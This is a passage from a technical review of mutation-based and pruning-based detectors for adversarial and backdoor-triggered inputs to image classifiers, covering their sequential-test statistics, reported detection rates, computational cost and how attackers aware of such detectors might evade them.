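The settings also affect how many mutants the test needs. Lowering both error levels to 0.01 moves the bounds to about ±4.60, so an alarm takes at least 23 mutants and clearance at least 363. Doubling $\rho$ raises the threshold to 11.92% but leaves $\delta$ unchanged, so the ratio between the two edges is closer to 1. Each label change then moves the log ratio only half as far, and an input with an LCR of 48% needs about 72 mutants instead of 33. These smaller steps explain why Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that a higher threshold requires more mutants.

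### What the error levels cover

The error levels limit only the probability of misjudging whether an input's LCR is above or below the threshold, not the probability of missing an attack. If no mutant relabels an adversarial image, the detector clears it after 233 mutants, and the test has made no error because the image's LCR is below the threshold.

For a given kind of attack, the share of missed inputs has a limit of roughly

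$$P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{adversarial}) \;\leq\; P\big(\varsigma(x) < p_0 \mid \text{adversarial}\big) + \alpha$$

The SPRT controls only $\alpha$. The other term depends on how well the LCR separates adversarial inputs from normal ones, and running more mutants can't reduce it.

The same is true of false alarms. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the settings above, Wang and colleagues' detector flagged 26% of normal inputs as adversarial, although $\beta$ was 0.05. This doesn't necessarily mean the SPRT failed. That rate would result if about a fifth of the normal images had an LCR above the lower edge of the indifference region, which is plausible given a standard deviation of 11 points.

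The guarantee also assumes that the detector draws each mutant independently. Making a new mutant for every step would satisfy this, but Wang and colleagues point out that making a set of accurate mutants beforehand can save time. The code repository *backdoor samples detection*, for example, runs its SPRT on stored sets of mutants. It adapts the method to find both adversarial inputs and inputs containing a trigger planted during training.

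For a single input, a stored set of mutants is still a random sample, so the error levels hold on average over all the sets the operator might have made. The operator has only one set, though, and if its mutants happen to be unusually stable around a certain kind of image, the detector will make the same mistake on many similar images. Retesting an image with the whole set won't correct it. The size of the set also limits the test's precision. For an input at the 5.96% threshold, the LCR over 500 mutants has a standard deviation of about 1.06 points, which is larger than the 0.596-point margin on either side of the threshold.

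### Inputs that remain undecided

The algorithm printed by Wang and colleagues appears to recalculate the ratio and compare it with the bounds only after a mutant changes the label. This does not affect alarms, because only a label change can push the ratio down to the alarm bound. But the algorithm cannot clear an input with a very low LCR until the next label change, and if the label never changes, it keeps running mutants forever. Chen and colleagues' printed algorithm puts the calculation in the same place.

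The program behind the experiments can't have behaved like this. Neuron-switch mutants for CIFAR-10 changed the labels of normal inputs only 0.02% of the time on average, so most of those inputs can't have had any label changes. Yet the detector classified 84.6% of them as normal. Either the program checked the ratio after every mutant, or it treated an input as normal if the mutants ran out before the test reached a decision. Neither paper says which happens in mMutant, the toolkit that Wang and colleagues released, so anyone reusing it would need to check the stopping rule in the code first.

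The choice matters because many inputs can remain undecided. According to Chen and colleagues, the original detector had a limit of 500 mutants. At the CIFAR-10 settings above, an input that has not reached a bound is still undecided after 500 mutants if 16 to 43 of them, or roughly 3% to 9%, have changed its label. The average for normal inputs, 5.05%, is inside that range. If the detector clears undecided inputs, it will also clear some whose LCR is above the threshold, and $\alpha$ no longer limits how often this happens. If it raises an alarm for them, $\beta$ no longer limits the rate of false alarms.

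Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to 100 mutants for both their own detector and the original. With a threshold as low as 5.96%, a detector could not accept any input as normal within that limit, because even an input whose label never changes needs 233 mutants. The detector would either flag each input as adversarial or leave it undecided, and their printed algorithm does not classify undecided inputs.

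## What the mutation experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested the full detector, which combines the mutants with the sequential test, using LeNet on MNIST and GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10. With its best mutation operator, the detector caught more than nine in ten adversarial inputs on both datasets, but it also flagged a tenth of the normal MNIST images and a quarter of the normal CIFAR-10 images.

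### The inputs in the test

The experimenters made 1,000 attempts with each of five attacks on each dataset and kept the inputs that fooled the network. Every group had 1,000 inputs except C&W on MNIST, where only 743 attempts worked. The version of C&W they used doesn't limit the size of the change, so it should nearly always succeed against an undefended network. The failure of a quarter of the attempts suggests that the attack was not well tuned. FGSM's change of 0.35 per pixel on MNIST was too large, because a person would easily notice it.

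The average detection rates include a sixth group, the images that the networks mislabelled without any attack. On CIFAR-10 the average may cover only five groups. Wang and colleagues write that they have no detection result for the black-box attack on that dataset because the attack's substitute network was less than 50% accurate, although their other tables include inputs from this attack.

The sequential test ran with $\rho = 1$, the most sensitive threshold, and with mutation rates of 0.05 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10.

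### Detection rates and false alarms

The table gives the average detection rate over the adversarial groups, the false alarm rate on 1,000 normal images, and the average number of mutants the detector ran on an adversarial input before reaching a decision.

| Operator | MNIST: detected | False alarms | Mutants | CIFAR-10: detected | False alarms | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inverse | 96.4% | 10.3% | 74.1 | 90.6% | 26.0% | 86.1 |
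| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 9.2% | 75.5 | 85.5% | 20.7% | 121.7 |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 7.1% | 105.4 | 74.8% | 18.4% | 176.2 |
| Neuron switch | 83.9% | 5.3% | 145.3 | 56.6% | 15.4% | 303 |

Activation inverse has the highest detection rate on both datasets, but also the highest false alarm rate. The operators rank in the same order in every column, so part of the difference between them comes from how sensitive each is at $\rho = 1$. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate makes activation inverse and Gaussian fuzzing almost equal, at about 86 points on MNIST and 65 on CIFAR-10. Neuron switch is clearly worse, at 79 and 41. Wang and colleagues recommend activation inverse and Gaussian fuzzing over the other two.

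The neuron-switch result for CIFAR-10 can't have come from mutants made at the stated mutation rate of 0.005. At $\rho = 1$, the sequential test needs at least 15 label changes to raise an alarm, which is 3% of 500 mutants. At a mutation rate of 0.005, no adversarial group had an average label change rate (LCR) above 0.86%, so fewer than a third of the images in any group could have reached 3%. Yet the reported detection rate was 56.6%. The most likely explanation is that this operator ran at the higher rate of 0.007, where the group averages were between 5% and 19%.

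With a higher $\rho$, the detector caught fewer adversarial inputs and raised fewer false alarms. Raising $\rho$ can improve the detector only to a limited extent. With activation inverse on CIFAR-10, the highest setting tested, $\rho = 3$, puts the threshold at 17.9%. This is little more than one standard deviation above the average LCR of normal images, so a fair number of them would probably still exceed it. The average LCRs for the black-box attack and FGSM are only 22% and 28%, and many of those inputs would fall below the threshold.

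### What a 26% false alarm rate means in use

The experiments used several times as many adversarial inputs as normal ones. In most deployed systems attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial and that the detector performs as it did on CIFAR-10 with activation inverse. The share of alarms that are real is then, by our own arithmetic,

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.906}{0.001 \times 0.906 + 0.999 \times 0.26} \approx 0.35\%$$

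In a million inputs that include 1,000 attacks, the detector would catch 906 of the attacks and raise about 260,000 false alarms. That is roughly 290 alarms to check for each attack caught. The other operators do little better on CIFAR-10, where at most 0.41% of their alarms are real. On MNIST, 0.9% of alarms are real for activation inverse and 1.6% for neuron switch.

An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is adversarial by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.906/0.26, or about 3.5. This is useful if attacks are already common. If one input in ten is adversarial, 28% of alarms are real. If only one in 1,000 is, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 26% to 0.09%, with the detection rate unchanged, for half the alarms to be real.

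The calculation counts as normal only the images that the network labels correctly, but a real stream also contains unmodified images that the network mislabels. If the detector flags those as often as it flags attacks, the alarm rate on unmodified CIFAR-10 images rises from 26% to about 32%, and the share of alarms that are attacks falls below 0.3%.

Clearing an input is more informative, in relative terms, than flagging one. About one in 7,900 of the inputs that pass is adversarial, compared with one in 1,000 of all inputs. This could be useful to an operator who can refuse a quarter of all traffic or send it to a slower, more thorough system.

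### How well the label change rate ranks inputs

The detection rates depend on the threshold, so they are a limited measure of the LCR itself. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated the LCR's AUROC and compared it with those of two earlier scores. One combines the density of normal training data around an input with the network's uncertainty about that input. The other, from Wang and colleagues' earlier detector, is how often the label changes when the input is altered at random. The results for CIFAR-10 were as follows.

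| Inputs | Density and uncertainty | Input changes | Activation inverse | Gaussian fuzzing | Weight shuffling | Neuron switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.722 | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.756 |
| JSMA | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.936 |
| C&W | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.899 | 0.846 |
| Black-box | – | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.707 |
| DeepFool | – | – | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
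| Mislabelled, no attack | – | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.833 |

On MNIST, all the mutation scores are between 0.909 and 0.998. Across both datasets, the best mutation operator beats both baselines in six of the ten comparisons for which a baseline exists. However, choosing the best of four operators after seeing the results favours mutation. Activation inverse alone wins five of the ten, and its lead for C&W on CIFAR-10 is only 0.004. The gaps in the table also suggest that Wang and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier publications, which would mean the comparison is partly between different networks. On CIFAR-10, mutating the network is clearly better than altering the input for JSMA and C&W, but worse for FGSM and the black-box attack.

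A group's average LCR is a poor guide to how easily the detector can separate that group from normal images. With activation inverse on MNIST at a mutation rate of 0.05, FGSM inputs have a higher average LCR than DeepFool inputs (54.5% against 50.3%) but a lower AUROC (0.974 against 0.988). This is probably because the LCRs of FGSM inputs vary more from image to image.

### The cost of running mutants

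Making an accurate mutant took between 1.4 and 7.7 seconds on MNIST and between 9 and 16 seconds on CIFAR-10, because the program has to test each candidate and discard inaccurate ones. Running an input through a mutant took 0.3 to 0.7 milliseconds. A detector that made new mutants for every CIFAR-10 image would need about 23 minutes per image to make the average of 86 mutants required with activation inverse, which is too slow to deploy. Making 500 mutants once and storing them takes a little over two hours, and the detector then only has to run each input through the stored mutants.

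Storing the mutants need not take much space either. An activation-inverse mutant for CIFAR-10 differs from the original network in only 40 neurons, so a list of those neurons is enough to rebuild it from the original.

Wang and colleagues state that with stored mutants the detector can judge an input within 0.1 seconds on one machine. This is consistent with the time for adversarial inputs, where 86 passes at 0.3 milliseconds each take about 26 milliseconds. Normal inputs take longer. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the sequential test needs at least 233 mutants, or 70 milliseconds, to judge an image normal, and an image with the average normal LCR would usually run through all 500 mutants, which takes 150 milliseconds. Running several mutants in parallel would shorten the time but not reduce the computation.

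Independent timings are less favourable. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, measured a version with 100 stored mutants on three tasks. It took 230 milliseconds per MNIST digit, 246 per traffic sign and about 435 per photograph of a face. The original networks took 1.5, 1.6 and 7 to 8 milliseconds to classify the same inputs. On all three tasks, it was the slowest of the four detectors they timed. The other three, which examine the network's internal activations, took 2 to 10 milliseconds on the two smaller networks and 40 to 206 on the faces.

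Researchers have reported even lower overheads for detectors that run the network only once. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) report 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds for *DISSECTOR*, which checks whether the network becomes steadily more confident from layer to layer. The difference matters for a service that screens video, though an operator with a few images a minute can ignore it.

### Pruned networks in place of mutants

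Chen and colleagues' graph-guided testing also reduces this computation by replacing the mutants with pruned and retrained networks. It keeps the LCR and the sequential test.

The pruning method starts with a random graph of 64 nodes, each linked to three others. In every layer of the network, it divides the channels (the outputs of the convolutional filters) among the nodes, so in a layer with 512 channels each node has eight. It keeps only the weights that connect channels whose nodes are linked in the graph, and sets the rest to zero. Because each node has three links out of a possible 64, 4.7% of the connections remain. The pruned network needs 5.22% of the original's arithmetic operations, and retraining restores most of its accuracy.

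A different random graph gives a different network. Chen and colleagues also controlled the average path length of each graph, the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. They made 100 graphs in each of six ranges, from 3–5 links to 13–15, by repeatedly swapping the ends of two links. Graphs with short paths gave slightly more accurate networks. These networks also separated adversarial inputs from normal ones best, possibly because information travels between neurons in fewer steps.

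The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the older VGG-16 on SVHN, a dataset of street photographs of house numbers. The pruned copies were at least 85.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 91.4% on SVHN, compared with 93.0% and 95.6% for the originals. Each detector could use at most 100 models per input.

| | CIFAR-10: detected | Models used | SVHN: detected | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
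| Graph-guided testing | 93.61% | 30.04 | 94.46% | 28.50 |
| Mutation | 74.74% | 51.12 | 44.79% | 77.16 |

Pruning saves more computation than using fewer models alone would. Thirty pruned models, each needing 5.22% of the original network's operations, together need about as many as 1.6 passes through that network, while 51 mutants need 51 passes. On SVHN, the mutants need about 52 times as many operations as the pruned models. However, the operator has to retrain every pruned network beforehand, which mutation avoids.

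The gap in detection rates probably exaggerates how much better the pruned networks are, because the limit of 100 models hurts mutation more. With the indifference region at a tenth of the threshold, as Chen and colleagues set it, an alarm still takes at least 15 label changes. An input with an LCR below 15% cannot reach that number in 100 models, even if its LCR is far above the threshold. Many adversarial inputs may therefore have counted as missed because the detector reached the limit of 100 mutants.

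Their AUROC results, which don't depend on the limit, support this reading. Averaged over the seven adversarial groups, activation inverse scores 0.924 on SVHN and 0.950 on CIFAR-10, while graph-guided testing scores 0.978 and 0.977. Activation inverse is therefore far more capable on SVHN than its 44.79% detection rate suggests. Gaussian fuzzing averages only 0.766 on SVHN, where the choice of operator matters more than the choice between activation inverse and pruning.

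### Inputs that the network classifies with confidence

Chen and colleagues had argued that mutation misses high-confidence adversarial inputs. To check this, they took 500 adversarial inputs for which the original network gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9. Mutation detected 58.7% of them on CIFAR-10 and 32.55% on SVHN, 16 and 12 points lower than on all adversarial inputs. Graph-guided testing detected 94.3% and 91.7%, almost the same as on all adversarial inputs.

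They then reduced the limit to 20 models. Mutation detected almost none of these inputs, while graph-guided testing still caught just over 61% on both datasets. Since an alarm takes at least 15 label changes, at least three-quarters of the pruned networks must have disagreed with the original on each input caught. This is strong evidence that the pruned networks behave differently from mutants. Mutation's near-zero result is weaker evidence, because even an input whose label changes in half of all mutants, which is plainly suspicious, would need about 30 mutants to raise an alarm.

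A probability of 0.9 is also a modest standard for high confidence, since the wrong class's logit can lead the next by as little as 2.2. A C&W attack with $\kappa = 10$ produces a lead of 10, or a probability above 0.999 with ten classes. Chen and colleagues selected their inputs from the output of ordinary attacks and did not run one designed to produce a wide margin. Such an attack would therefore probably cause a larger drop for mutation than they measured, and the result for graph-guided testing doesn't show how well that method would work against one.

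### Other ways to need fewer mutants

Graph-guided pruning keeps every channel in each layer but sets most of the weights between channels to zero. This speeds up the network only if the software removes or skips the zeros. Channel pruning deletes whole channels along with the filters that compute them, leaving an ordinary network with narrower layers that uses less memory and runs faster without special software. A detector can use channel-pruned copies in the same way, by retraining them, comparing their labels with the original network's and treating frequent disagreement as a sign of attack. However, channel pruning is less selective, because deleting a channel removes all of its connections, including useful ones.

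NetChopper, the tool Wang, Chen and Xu (2023) present in *Freeze-and-mutate*, identifies the part of the network most closely associated with what it learned in training, leaves that core unchanged, and mutates only the rest. Predictions for normal inputs should depend mainly on the core, so their labels should stay the same, and a few of these mutants would be able to replace many random ones. In tests that included LeNet-4 on MNIST and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they report AUROC scores generally better than or comparable to those of mMutant, the original mutation toolkit, with little added running time. They also tested NetChopper on inputs unlike anything in the training data, which a deployed network will receive more often than attacks.

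### Backdoor inputs change their label too rarely

Mutation can also expose backdoor attacks, for which the warning sign is an unusually low LCR. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with the network during training so that it gives a chosen label to any input with a particular mark, the trigger. Jin and colleagues, for example, added a white 4 × 4 pixel square to the corner of 6,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and labelled them all "1". The trained network classified ordinary digits correctly but gave the label "1" to nearly every digit that had the square.

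A trigger has to work on any image, so the network learns a strong response to it, and triggered inputs tend to lie far from the decision boundary. Light mutation changes the labels of many adversarial inputs but not those of normal or triggered inputs. Jin and colleagues therefore mutate the network much more heavily, so that most normal images get new labels while most triggered images keep theirs. The sequential test works as before, except that the detector raises an alarm when the LCR is below the threshold.

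The two tests can run one after the other. The detector first applies light mutation and flags the input as adversarial if its label changes too often. If the input passes, the detector applies heavy mutation and flags it as triggered if its label changes too rarely. A normal input should keep its label under light mutation but lose it under heavy mutation.

For triggered inputs, the heavy-mutation test had an AUROC of 0.927 on MNIST and 0.818 on traffic signs. On a VGG-16 network for faces, it reached 0.965 with a square trigger but only 0.808 with a faint watermark across the whole image. Some triggered inputs were close enough to the decision boundary to change their labels along with the normal ones. All three rival detectors did better on MNIST and traffic signs. A score based on how closely an input's internal activations resemble those of training images with the same label reached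 at least 0.992 in every test except the watermark, where it fell to 0.709.

Jin and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off neurons at random, in place of Gaussian fuzzing. Dropout separated triggered from normal images on the large face network but failed on the small MNIST one. They suggest that in such a simple network the backdoor depends on only a few neurons, so dropout disrupts the backdoor as easily as the response to a normal image.

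### Repeated tests and later work

Chen and colleagues reran the published mutation code on CIFAR-10 with a different network, so their experiments also check the original results. For activation inverse, their AUROC scores are within 0.03 of the originals on the five groups of inputs common to both studies. They got 0.921 for FGSM, compared with Wang and colleagues' 0.896, and 0.917 for C&W, compared with 0.926. Gaussian fuzzing reproduced less well, and its AUROC on C&W was about 0.06 lower than the original. So the LCR separates these attacks from normal images on more than one network, at least when the attacks use nearly the same settings.

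Jin and colleagues also tested light mutation against C&W, using their own implementation of Gaussian fuzzing. The AUROC was 0.976 on MNIST and 0.939 on traffic signs. On faces, it was 0.925 for one network and 0.849 for the other. The two face networks had the same architecture but differed in the trigger that the researchers had planted. Because performance varied that much between such similar networks, a detector like this needs testing on the exact network it will protect. Jin and colleagues had also tuned the amount of mutation separately for each task, so default settings might give worse results.

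The face network takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, the largest inputs in any of these mutation tests. Wang and colleagues used only small images, as did Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues expect both methods to carry over to other kinds of data, such as time series, but they didn't test this, and their way of mapping a graph onto a network works only for convolutional networks.

We found no 2025 or 2026 replication of the mutation detector. Research on mutating networks continues, but mostly for its original purpose of judging test sets. *MuFF* (2025) investigates why mutants made after training are less sensitive to the quality of a test set than mutants trained from altered code or data. *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (2025) speeds up the running of many mutants, and uses all four of the detector's operators plus one more. Grouping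 similar mutants might also speed up a detector, which likewise spends most of its time on mutants that give the same answer. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) cites the detector among earlier uses of mutation. Among recent runtime detectors, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and *AdvScan* (2026) analyses the power that the hardware draws while the network runs.

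## Mutation detectors against an attacker who knows about them

Wang and colleagues tested their detector only against zero-knowledge attacks, which don't take the detector into account. Chen and colleagues added two more attacks of the same kind. We found no later study that attacks the mutation detector using knowledge of how it works. We can still check the reasoning behind the method and look at experiments on other detectors that randomly vary the network.

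### The near-boundary premise

Wang and colleagues' explanation relies on adversarial inputs lying just past the decision boundary. That is true for attacks that minimise the change to the input, but not for adversarial inputs in general. An adversarial input only has to be close to the original and get the wrong label, which is possible well past the boundary. Wang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to most of the adversarial inputs that existing methods produce, but an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to use a different method.

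The simple model from earlier gives an estimate of how much further an attacker might have to move an input to avoid detection. A normal input is 2 units from the boundary, and each mutation shifts the boundary by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who moves the input 2.2 units, to just past the boundary, gets a label change rate (LCR) of 42%. Moving it 3.6 units reduces the LCR to 5.5%, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 5.96%. Moving it 4 units reduces the LCR to 2.3%, the same as for the unaltered image. In this model, avoiding detection takes at most about twice the smallest change that alters the label. Real boundaries are curved, and an image may enter a third class before it gets that far, so the factor of two is only a rough guide.

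The attacker's simplest way to move an input away from the boundary is to require a wide margin on the original network, as C&W does with a large $\kappa$. However, a wide margin on one network doesn't guarantee that others will give the input the same label. When Chen and colleagues selected adversarial inputs that the original network classified with confidence, mutation detected fewer of them, but still 59% on CIFAR-10.

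Neither study tested PGD, which doesn't minimise the change to the input. An attacker using PGD might therefore produce inputs far from the decision boundary, even without knowing about the detector.

### A wrong label that most mutants share

To evade this detector, an informed attacker needs a small change to the input that makes the network and most of its mutants give the same wrong label. A mutant that gives a different wrong label still counts as a label change. With activation-inverse mutants on CIFAR-10 and $\rho = 1$, the sequential test reliably clears an input if about 95% of mutants agree with the original network.

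This is harder than fooling one network. But the mutants are similar to the original by design, so a change that fools the original will often fool them too.

Wang and colleagues' best operator missed 9.4% of the adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10, even though the attacks were not designed to evade detection. An attacker with a copy of the detector could discard the inputs it flags and use the rest. If each attempt had an independent 9.4% chance of passing, ten attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts on a single image are unlikely to be independent, but some attackers can choose among many images.

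Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes evasion easier. At $\rho = 3$ the CIFAR-10 threshold is 17.9%, and the attacker needs only about 83% of mutants to agree.

### Why randomness does not settle the matter

To prepare an input that evades the detector, an attacker needs to know how it generates its random mutants, but not which ones it will run. The LCR is an average over all the mutants the method could produce, and the detector works only because different samples of mutants give similar estimates of it. Otherwise the same image might pass on one run and fail on the next.

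An attacker can estimate the same average. Suppose they test an adversarial input on 100 of their own mutants that they did not use to create it, and none changes the label. If the true LCR were 3% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The attacker can then be fairly confident that the defender's mutants will rarely change the label either.

Attackers can also optimise an average of this kind directly, using a technique called expectation over transformation. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, credit it to Anish Athalye and colleagues and give a one-step version for classifiers with random outputs:

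$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x J\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[F_\theta(x)],\, y\big)\Big)$$

Here $F_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from a network with random weights $\theta$. The attack targets the average prediction, estimated in practice by the mean over a few random draws. Averaging removes much of the randomness that was supposed to protect the network.

The average of the networks' losses can be high even if most of the networks are still right. Suppose three networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001. Their average loss is 3.1, which looks like a successful attack, but almost all of it comes from the third network. Their average probability for the correct class is 0.6, so the combined prediction is still right, and the loss on that average is 0.5. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction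 rather than the average of the losses.

A stored set of mutants offers even less randomness. Once the defender has made 500 mutants, they are a fixed ensemble, and an attacker who obtains them can treat them as one large network. An attacker who has only the original network can make similar mutants, because the mutation operators are public and making an accurate mutant takes seconds.

### Dropout uncertainty under an informed attack

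The tested detector most similar to the mutation detector is one that Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its score is the uncertainty part of the density-and-uncertainty baseline in the AUROC comparison. The score relies on dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons each time the network runs. *DeepMutation* has a similar operator, which sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, but Wang and colleagues' detector doesn't use it.

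The detector runs the input $L$ times with different neurons switched off and calculates

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

where $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $r$. This is the sum of the variances of those probabilities. It is zero if every run gives the same output, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

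Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs. Suppose 29 of them label an image "dog" with complete certainty and one labels it "cat" with complete certainty. Then

$$U = 1 - (29/30)^2 - (1/30)^2 \approx 0.064$$

One threshold that Carlini and Wagner used on MNIST was 0.02, so a single confident disagreement would raise an alarm. The mutation detector is more tolerant, because one label change in 30 is an LCR of 3.3%, below its threshold of 4.4% for activation inverse on MNIST.

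The dropout detector did well against attackers unaware of it. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA inputs with a false alarm rate below 1%, and 75% of C&W inputs. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of C&W inputs.

Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack combined the classifier and the detector into a single function to fool both. It failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the inputs. The uncertainty score comes from probabilities that can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no constant balanced it against the other terms of the attack.

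The second attack targeted agreement between dropout versions of the network instead of the uncertainty score itself. It searched for one input that many different versions would all give the attacker's chosen label, since uncertainty is low when they agree. It succeeded 98% of the time.

The attack needed larger changes to the input than it did against the undefended network. On MNIST the average $L_2$ distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, about five times the undefended figure according to Carlini and Wagner. Only one other detector in their study, which measured the density of training data, forced a larger change on MNIST, at 3.81. On CIFAR-10 the next largest increase was 34%.

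Carlini and Wagner argue that dropout is harder to evade because the attacker can't predict which neurons it will remove, so an adversarial input has to transfer to networks the attacker has not seen. On CIFAR-10, making an input that transfers to another network takes about four times the change needed to fool a known one. They considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

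The same attack might need a smaller change against mutants than against dropout. Dropout usually disables a much larger share of the neurons than mutation alters, and the accuracy filter removes the mutants that differ most from the original. But training with dropout teaches a network to tolerate missing neurons, while the original network is not trained to tolerate mutation. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

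### Other networks with random weights

Bayesian neural networks provide more recent evidence. Training one produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each weight. To classify an image, the program draws several networks from this distribution and averages their predictions. If the predictions differ, the result is uncertain, and a detector can treat that uncertainty as a sign of attack.

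Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. They discarded the most uncertain images first, measured accuracy on those that remained, and averaged that accuracy over all discard rates. If the attack always fools the classifier, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that discards all the clean images first 12.5%.

The table gives results for dropout and for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the weights more exactly but is too slow for large networks. The two-stage attack first changes the label and then lowers the uncertainty.

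| Source of random networks | FGSM | PGD | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, MNIST | 83% | 25% | 27% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77% | 23% | 20% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MNIST | 87% | 63% | 60% |

The PGD attack averaged over random networks but was not designed to lower the uncertainty. The dropout networks' uncertainty was still typically lower on its inputs than on clean images, so the detector did worse than chance. FGSM inputs remained fairly easy to detect, so a designer who tested only FGSM would have concluded that the detector worked. Detection was more robust with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, it fell to 48% under PGD and 41% under the two-stage attack.

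These experiments measured uncertainty in the predicted probabilities rather than the LCR, so we can't infer from them how the mutation detector would perform. But they show that adversarial inputs are not always fragile under random changes to the network. They also make it a more serious gap that neither mutation study tested PGD.

Earlier claims that Bayesian networks resist attack relied partly on faulty tests. Two studies had reported that networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept about 97% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. Feng and colleagues found that the code averaged gradients instead of predictions, applied softmax twice and often produced gradients of zero. When they corrected these faults, accuracy fell to 2.2%. They also corrected errors in a study by Smith and Gal that used dropout uncertainty to detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. After the corrections, detection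 was no better than chance.

Two other papers offer similar evidence. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) argues that Bayesian networks make robust predictions, but describes detectors that use the networks' uncertainty as easy to fool. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) reports adversarial inputs with no unusual uncertainty, although Feng and colleagues describe that attack as targeting Gaussian process classifiers, a different kind of probabilistic model.

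Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) make the main contrary claim in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*. Their detector, BATER, also uses random weights, but it compares the distribution of values inside the network with the distribution for training images of the predicted class. They report reasonable performance against high-confidence inputs and against an attack they designed with knowledge of the detector.

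Li and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that random weights make the outputs for an altered image differ from those for the original at least as much as fixed weights do. They compare the two for the same alteration, so the result doesn't rule out an alteration for which both differences are small, which is what an informed attacker would look for.

### Mutants as a tool for the attacker

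Mutants can also make attacks stronger. *MUTEN* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses them to overcome gradient masking, in which an attacker gets no useful gradient from a network even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. Some defences cause masking on purpose, and it can also arise by itself in deep networks. The original network's gradient may be close to zero for an image while its mutants' gradients are not, so MUTEN averages the gradients of the original and several mutants. It makes these mutants with the mutation detector's four operators and one more.

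With PGD and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adding one mutant raised the attack's success rate on a VGG-16 network by 32 percentage points, and adding ten raised it by 43. C&W's success rate was lower with one mutant than with none, but rose by 21 points with more. Guo and colleagues found that, with very small budgets, mutants could make no difference or lower the success rate.

A later version of the work, *MUTEN* by Hu, Guo and colleagues, tested the method on four defences that mask gradients. PGD succeeded 82% to 96% of the time with mutants, compared with baselines of 50% to 67%. These baselines look weak, because ordinary PGD with the same budget reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to below 5% in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Some of MUTEN's gain may therefore come from making up for a poorly tuned attack.

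Neither version ran the mutation detector or measured the LCR of the resulting inputs. An attack counted as successful if it fooled the original network, whatever labels the mutants gave. But an attack that follows the average gradient of several mutants should tend to find inputs that fool them too, which is what an attacker needs to evade the detector. Diverse mutants helped the attack more than similar ones did.

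### Possible replies from the defender

Chen and colleagues argue that detectors that use several models should resist informed attackers better, because an attacker can easily add a single model's detection score to the attack as a penalty. They describe all the detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded as single-model methods. That description doesn't really fit the dropout detector, which compares 30 altered versions of the network for every input.

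A weaker form of the argument is plausible. If transferability determines how much the attacker must change the image, evasion should require a larger change when the networks share fewer adversarial inputs. Pruned and retrained networks probably share fewer than mutants do, which would fit Chen and colleagues' results on high-confidence inputs. But they did not test their detector against an attacker who knew about it, so how much larger the change would have to be is unknown.

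The defender could also keep the mutants secret or make new ones for each input. Dropout switches off a new random set of neurons on every run, and this did not stop the informed attack. Carlini and Wagner tested secrecy by giving the attacker a network trained on different data from the defender's. On MNIST, 90% of the adversarial inputs still worked, and 98% did when their average distance from the original images rose from 3.68 to 4.23. We found no such test with mutants. Making new mutants for every image would be too slow unless the defender had many machines.

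The strongest reply is that the attacker must make a larger change, which a person or another check might notice. Carlini and Wagner measured this for dropout. On MNIST, a distance of 3.68 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by about 13% of its range, and they judged such changes close to visible. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 1.1 spread the same way changes each colour value by only 2%, below the 3% allowed by the usual 8/255 budget, and they judged the result imperceptible. We found no measurement of how much larger the change would have to be for the mutation detector.

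## Detectors that alter the input and compare the answers

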